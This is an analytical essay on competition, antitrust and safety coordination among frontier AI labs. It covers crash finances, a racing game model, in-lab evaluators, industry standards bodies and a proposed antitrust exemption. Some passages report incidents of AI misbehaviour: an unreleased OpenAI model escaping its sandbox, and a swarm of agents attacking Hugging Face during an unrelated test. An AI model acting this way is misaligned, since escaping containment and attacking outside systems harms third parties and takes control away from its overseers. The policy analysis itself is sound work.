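In 1873 the bank of Jay Cooke, the Northern Pacific Railway's financier, collapsed. More than 100 railroads failed and a five-year depression followed, according to *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026). The Northern Pacific went bankrupt again in the 1890s, and in 1901 the financier J. P. Morgan and his allies put it under the same holding company as its main competitor. The Supreme Court broke up the combination in 1904. This supports Wheeler's claim that crashes lead to mergers, though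 the merger came 28 years after the first crash and followed a second one.

Anthropic's accounts show how this could happen to a lab. The company had $131 billion on hand in October 2026. The estimate below, in billions of dollars, assumes that its revenue suddenly halved from the third-quarter pace, its commitments covered all its compute, and its other costs stayed the same. It also spreads the payments due after September 2027 evenly up to the end of 2030.

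| | Year to September 2027 | Year to September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments due | 70 | 116 |
| Other costs, without the donation charge | 23 | 23 |
| Revenue | 34 | 34 |
| Shortfall | 59 | 105 |
| Cash left at the end | 72 | None |

Anthropic would run out of money about 20 months after the fall. It could last longer by canceling some contracts, cutting staff or selling shares, although few investors would buy AI shares in a crash. OpenAI may be at greater risk, since its operating loss in 2025 was larger than its revenue.

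Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be the natural rescuers. They own shares in the labs and would be among the suppliers waiting for payment, so they could accept more shares instead of cash. American merger law makes such rescues easier by letting a company that is about to fail sell itself even to a close competitor, if it can't reorganize and has looked without success for a buyer that would harm competition less. If a crash hit every AI company at once, there might be no less harmful buyer.

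Wheeler's argument also requires the largest companies to stay healthy. An expert interviewed in the *Harvard Gazette*'s *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble* (2025) thought they were largely insulated, and the AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that they can afford short-term losses. Their resilience is less certain now that some of them are borrowing to build data centers. The largest companies still have advertising, shopping and office software to fall back on, which Anthropic and OpenAI mostly lack.

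A crash could help newcomers too. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, internet companies could use cheap fiber-optic cable that bankrupt firms had laid. Idle data centers would make compute cheap for anyone who still had money. But AI chips lose their value in a few years, so a newcomer would have to act much faster than those internet companies did.

The government might rescue the labs itself. Scherer argues in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that this would make the public pay for a bad bet. A rescue would keep more labs in business, but if the government took shares in several of them, it would become another common owner, with far more power over them than Amazon has.

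### The case against intervening

Economists and lawyers who oppose early rules think governments could freeze the market before anyone knows what it will look like. ICLE warns that intervening "before market structures have stabilized" could discourage innovation. The DMA's list of services illustrates the problem, since EU lawmakers finished the law a few months before ChatGPT came out.

Partnership rules could also have stopped Anthropic from growing. In November 2024 it ranked fourth among the labs, and much of its money came from Amazon and Google. If the FTC had banned cloud companies from investing in labs, OpenAI would have lost Microsoft's money too, but Google would have kept its own lab and its advertising profits. A ban on only exclusive terms avoids most of this harm because cloud companies can still invest.

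Merger rules have a similar drawback. Investors in start-ups often expect to get their money back by selling to a larger company, so fewer of them will fund a new lab if the obvious buyers aren't allowed to bid. If a government blocks the sale of a failing lab, the lab may also stay in business for a while, using chips and researchers that a better company could have used.

Rules that slow everyone down can also favor the leader. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear a slowdown at the largest companies would strengthen them just as others are catching up. Heavy paperwork also favors the leader, because a start-up can't hire a thousand compliance lawyers the way a lab with $80 billion of revenue can.

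These objections apply most strongly to separation and price regulation, which require a regulator to decide how the industry should be organized. They apply less to portability and bans on exclusivity, which let customers and labs choose for themselves.

### A lab that leads by merit

US law lets a lab win a monopoly by having the best model. The Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that a monopolist may also charge monopoly prices and rarely has to help its competitors. A lab that kept its best model for its own research would therefore probably not break American antitrust law, even if no rival could then catch up. The EU's Digital Markets Act can impose duties without proof of misconduct, but those duties concern access to a gatekeeper's services and don't require a lab to release a model.

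Competition authorities are also slow. *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) argues that enforcement after the fact can't keep up with technology markets, and the Google case supports this. Even under the DMA, which its drafters meant to be faster, almost 19 months will pass between the opening of the cloud investigations and the compliance deadline in June 2027. If the length of tasks AI models can do kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 36-fold in that time.

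Only one of Korinek and Vipra's proposals could restrain a fast-moving leader. It would require labs to share research results and quickly give outsiders access to their most intelligent tools. For instance, requiring access within a month of when a lab starts using a model would limit the head start the lab gets from keeping models in-house.

The same deadline would have forced Anthropic to give competitors Mythos Preview while the software flaws it could find were still unpatched. It would also make models easier to steal or distill. Korinek and Vipra accept that safety may limit such sharing. A narrower rule could let a lab delay release but require it to tell a regulator what its unreleased models can do. If the delay lasted too long, the lab would have to stop using those models for its own AI research. The regulator would need staff inside the lab to check this, because outsiders can't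 see which model the lab's researchers are using.

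## Whether competing labs can agree on safety without forming a cartel

Keeping several labs in business could make all of them less careful. A lab that spends six extra months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and then have less money for compute. This is the strongest objection to a multipolar outcome, because it applies even if the people running every lab want to be careful. The labs could agree to slow down together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products look a lot like a cartel.

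### Why two careful labs might race

Suppose two labs, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion in profit. Each can slow down to test its models properly, or race. If they make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one races, it gets $80 billion and the other gets $20 billion. The chance of a disaster that wipes out the whole market is 10% if both slow down, 30% if one races and 50% if both race. The table shows expected profits in billions of dollars, with lab A's first.

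| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| **A races** | 56, 14 | 25, 25 |

Labs A and B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A earns $11 billion more by racing than by slowing down, and the same is true for B. So both race and expect $25 billion each, though each could have had $45 billion if both had slowed down.

The table counts only lost profit. If a disaster would also cost each lab a further *D*, racing adds 20 percentage points to the chance of paying it, so a lab does better to slow down when

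$$0.2 \times D > 11$$

That means *D* only has to exceed $55 billion, far less than the harm some lab leaders say they fear. So if they mean what they say, something else must be keeping them in the race. One likely reason is that each lab thinks its own models are safer than its rivals' and that the world would be worse off if it fell behind.

A penalty can also change the result if its expected cost exceeds the $11 billion a lab gains by racing. If a regulator caught racers half the time, the fine would have to exceed $22 billion. A bipartisan House bill would set the penalty at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which is less than seven minutes of Anthropic's sales at their October pace.

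Verification can work even without fines. Suppose two labs agree to slow down for two years, and each will start racing as soon as it learns that the other has cheated. If profits and risks build up evenly, a lab that cheats undetected for a fraction *d* of the period expects 56*d* + 25(1 − *d*). This is less than the 45 it would expect from keeping the agreement if *d* is below about 0.65, so inspectors would have to catch the cheating within about 15 months. They would have far less time during an intelligence explosion, when a few months' head start might be enough to win.

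Inspectors would also have to be careful about what they told the other labs. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams that can trade safety for speed. In the model, the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk. Inspectors should probably report whether a lab is keeping its safety promises and say little about how capable its models are.

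### One leader with time to spare

If close competition causes the danger, a single lab far ahead of the rest might be safer. A lab with a one-year lead can spend six months on safety and still be first. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its 2018 charter, where it promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping.

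But a leader with time to spare could use it to extend its lead instead of working on safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. It would also be the only judge of whether its models were safe, with no comparable lab whose results might show that it had missed something. And the labs would compete even harder to become the leader. If a lab that raced alone took the whole market in the example above, the gain from racing would rise from $11 billion to $25 billion.

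A lab can sometimes slow down without a large lead. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it during tests. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt it competitively, but it had still launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, though the rivals might be hard to persuade. The pause in training may also have been less of a sacrifice than usual, because OpenAI was so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

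Anthropic has long argued that a careful lab at the frontier can make the race safer by showing that safety and commercial success go together. Many people now reject this argument. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By November 24, the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

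The statement shows how little credit a lab now gets for good intentions. A lab that races reluctantly may behave much like one that simply wants to win, and outsiders can't tell them apart unless they can check what happens inside. But signatures don't measure how safe a company is, and the signers probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead, because they also included people who want AI to advance faster.

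### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei proposed a way to let them check in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted to slow down for two reasons. AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, during a test unrelated to the site. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

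Amodei's first step is to put outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, inside every frontier lab, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. The second step is for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third step is for democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, though it would be difficult to check that they complied.

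He wants labs to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have, but he isn't asking labs to stop training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### OpenAI's standards and an industry regulator

OpenAI's proposals focus on how labs would know when to slow down. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 21, calls for national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals, so OpenAI wants common rules for self-improving AI while continuing to develop it.

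OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, goes further by proposing limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. Under Altman and Greg Brockman's proposal, a lab would have to show at each threshold that it had adequate safeguards before continuing. The first check would be how well people can monitor the model. They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one sign that a model has reached a threshold. They leave open where the first threshold should be and what a lab would have to show to pass it.

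Perplexity would be hard to use across labs. A model's score depends on the test text and on how the lab splits it into tokens, so the labs would have to agree on both. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether people can monitor the model.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Such a body could set common tests and rules, but an agreement to delay models might still break antitrust law.

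### The proposed antitrust exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23 that would remove much of this legal risk. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and assistance, including staff and software, to deal with certain AI security risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks.

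The risks include theft or distillation by China and other named adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. They also include AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these outcomes. The bill would therefore permit much of what Amodei wants in his second step.

Companies using the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for almost no other purpose. Before delaying anything together, they would have to tell the Justice Department's antitrust chief in writing what the risk was and what they planned to restrict. The department could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their case, or if their agreement was likely to increase the risks overall.

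*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office that names Google among the bill's supporters, lists price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts under "What Stays Illegal". But the bill's clause ruling these out applies only to sharing information, not to agreements to delay. A plain price-fixing deal would still be illegal, because it doesn't limit AI to reduce a security risk. However, if the labs agreed to sell a model that is good at hacking only to a list of large customers, the agreement would limit a dangerous model's use but could also look like a boycott of everyone else.

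The exemption is not yet law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. In mid-November, however, antitrust experts were still debating whether there should be an exemption. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is the clearest commitment already in force among all these proposals.

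### Do the labs need an exemption?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law already stops useful cooperation. Its authors advised the bill's sponsors. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. The Forum's director testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

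A joint delay is legally riskier than sharing information. A delay by one lab does little to stop distillation while its rivals sell similar models, but a court might treat an agreement among labs to hold back products as automatically illegal, however good its purpose. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise not to sue, but private plaintiffs and states could still sue.

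Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still opposed an exemption. Many preferred guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected this defense.

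One of the Chamber's experts suggested another solution, direct government regulation of frontier AI. If Congress required every lab to wait three months before a release, the labs would not need an agreement. But Congress may not act in time. Even the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks came 20 months after the agencies issued guidance on the subject.

### Whether a pact would restrict output

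In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow argues that the labs mainly want protection from one another. He says customers can switch chatbots so easily that each lab has to keep paying for a better model before it has earned back the cost of the last one. The labs could escape this by agreeing not to compete, but that is illegal, so they would benefit if fear of superintelligence persuaded the government to allow it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

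Doctorow overstates the labs' losses when he writes that they lose money on every use. Anthropic earns far more from its customers than it spends on serving them. But his argument doesn't depend on this claim, since even a profitable lab would like to spend less on training. In Amodei's example, a mature lab spends $50 billion a year on training and makes a $50 billion profit. If two such labs agreed to halve their training spending, each would save $25 billion a year, and its profit would rise by half as long as its customers kept paying the same.

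A pact to slow down would therefore restrict output by making customers wait longer for better models. If the danger is real, the benefit of the delay could still far exceed what customers lose, and a pact that raises its members' profits is easier to keep. But higher profits would also give the labs a reason to prolong the delay after the danger had passed, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay can last.

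Such a pact would be less profitable because followers could catch up. Open-weight models are less than a year behind, so the best of them would close the gap during a year's standstill. Doctorow sees this as one of the main obstacles to a pact among American labs. The threat from followers also gives the labs a commercial reason to support the bill's other purpose, joint action against distillation. Slowing the followers could keep dangerous abilities from criminals for longer, but it would also protect the labs' prices during their own slowdown.

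Companies have also used cooperation to avoid improving safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI labs could similarly agree on a weak common test and have no reason to do more than it requires. An American exemption would not protect them from European competition law if the agreement affected customers in Europe.

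### Small companies and the cost of compliance

The investor Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, is more worried about who writes the rules. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that he called what OpenAI and Anthropic are pushing "very dangerous" because it could create an oligopoly that controls AI policy alongside the government. Lonsdale owns part of Anthropic, said he was proud of it, and would profit from rules that protected the company. This makes his criticism more credible, though he also backs companies that might benefit from cheaper models.

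The labs reply that their rules would exempt small companies. A commentary in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly argued for exempting companies that aren't working at the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, nearly five times the estimate for GPT-4. It applies its strictest requirements only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

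Applying safety requirements only to companies above a threshold addresses much of the complaint about cost. If evaluators, lawyers and reports cost a lab $50 million a year, that would be 0.06% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but more than 8% for a lab with revenue of $600 million. A company that only builds applications on other labs' models would pay nothing.

The threshold is hardest to set for a new lab that could challenge the leaders. A threshold based on revenue exempts a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales, even if it is training a dangerous model. Basing the threshold on spending would cover that start-up, but would also impose the cost of evaluation on the kind of company most likely to break up an oligopoly. A government could reduce this conflict by paying for the evaluators itself, or by charging each lab in proportion to its revenue.

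The content of safety rules can matter more than the cost of following them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the results and regular risk reports, and hire independent evaluators. An open-weight developer can do all of this. But no open-weight model could meet a standard that also required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. There is a good safety argument for requiring this, but doing so would also remove the leading labs' cheapest competitors.

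Industry bodies have shut out competitors in this way before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, brought 230 new members to a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association. Members then rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The makers had argued that plastic was a fire risk, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could still be sued under antitrust law. An AI standards body would be easier to capture if only the largest labs had votes.

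### Who supervises the talks

Outsiders would know little about agreements made under the Banks and Schiff bill. The Justice Department would have to keep the labs' notices secret and could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Some secrecy makes sense, because a notice might describe a flaw that attackers could exploit. But a start-up harmed by an agreement might never learn about it. The labs also wouldn't need the department's approval and could start the delay as soon as they filed the notice.

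An industry body could supervise its members more closely, but only if membership were mandatory. By law, nearly all American brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules. A voluntary AI body would lack government approval of its rules, and labs could stay out of it. SpaceX's AI division, for example, has not joined the Frontier Model Forum.

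Even FINRA's model has failed badly. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit on each trade high. In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor had not properly policed its own members.

Evaluators inside the labs would see more than an industry body or the Justice Department would. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The political scientist Dave Karpf objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run, and Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's autumn assessment.

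Karpf is right that access alone isn't enough, but evaluators without legal powers could still make a pact easier to keep. In the two-lab example, each lab only needs to know whether the other is cheating, and can respond by racing again. This would work only if the evaluators were allowed to tell the other lab about a breach without first asking the lab that committed it.
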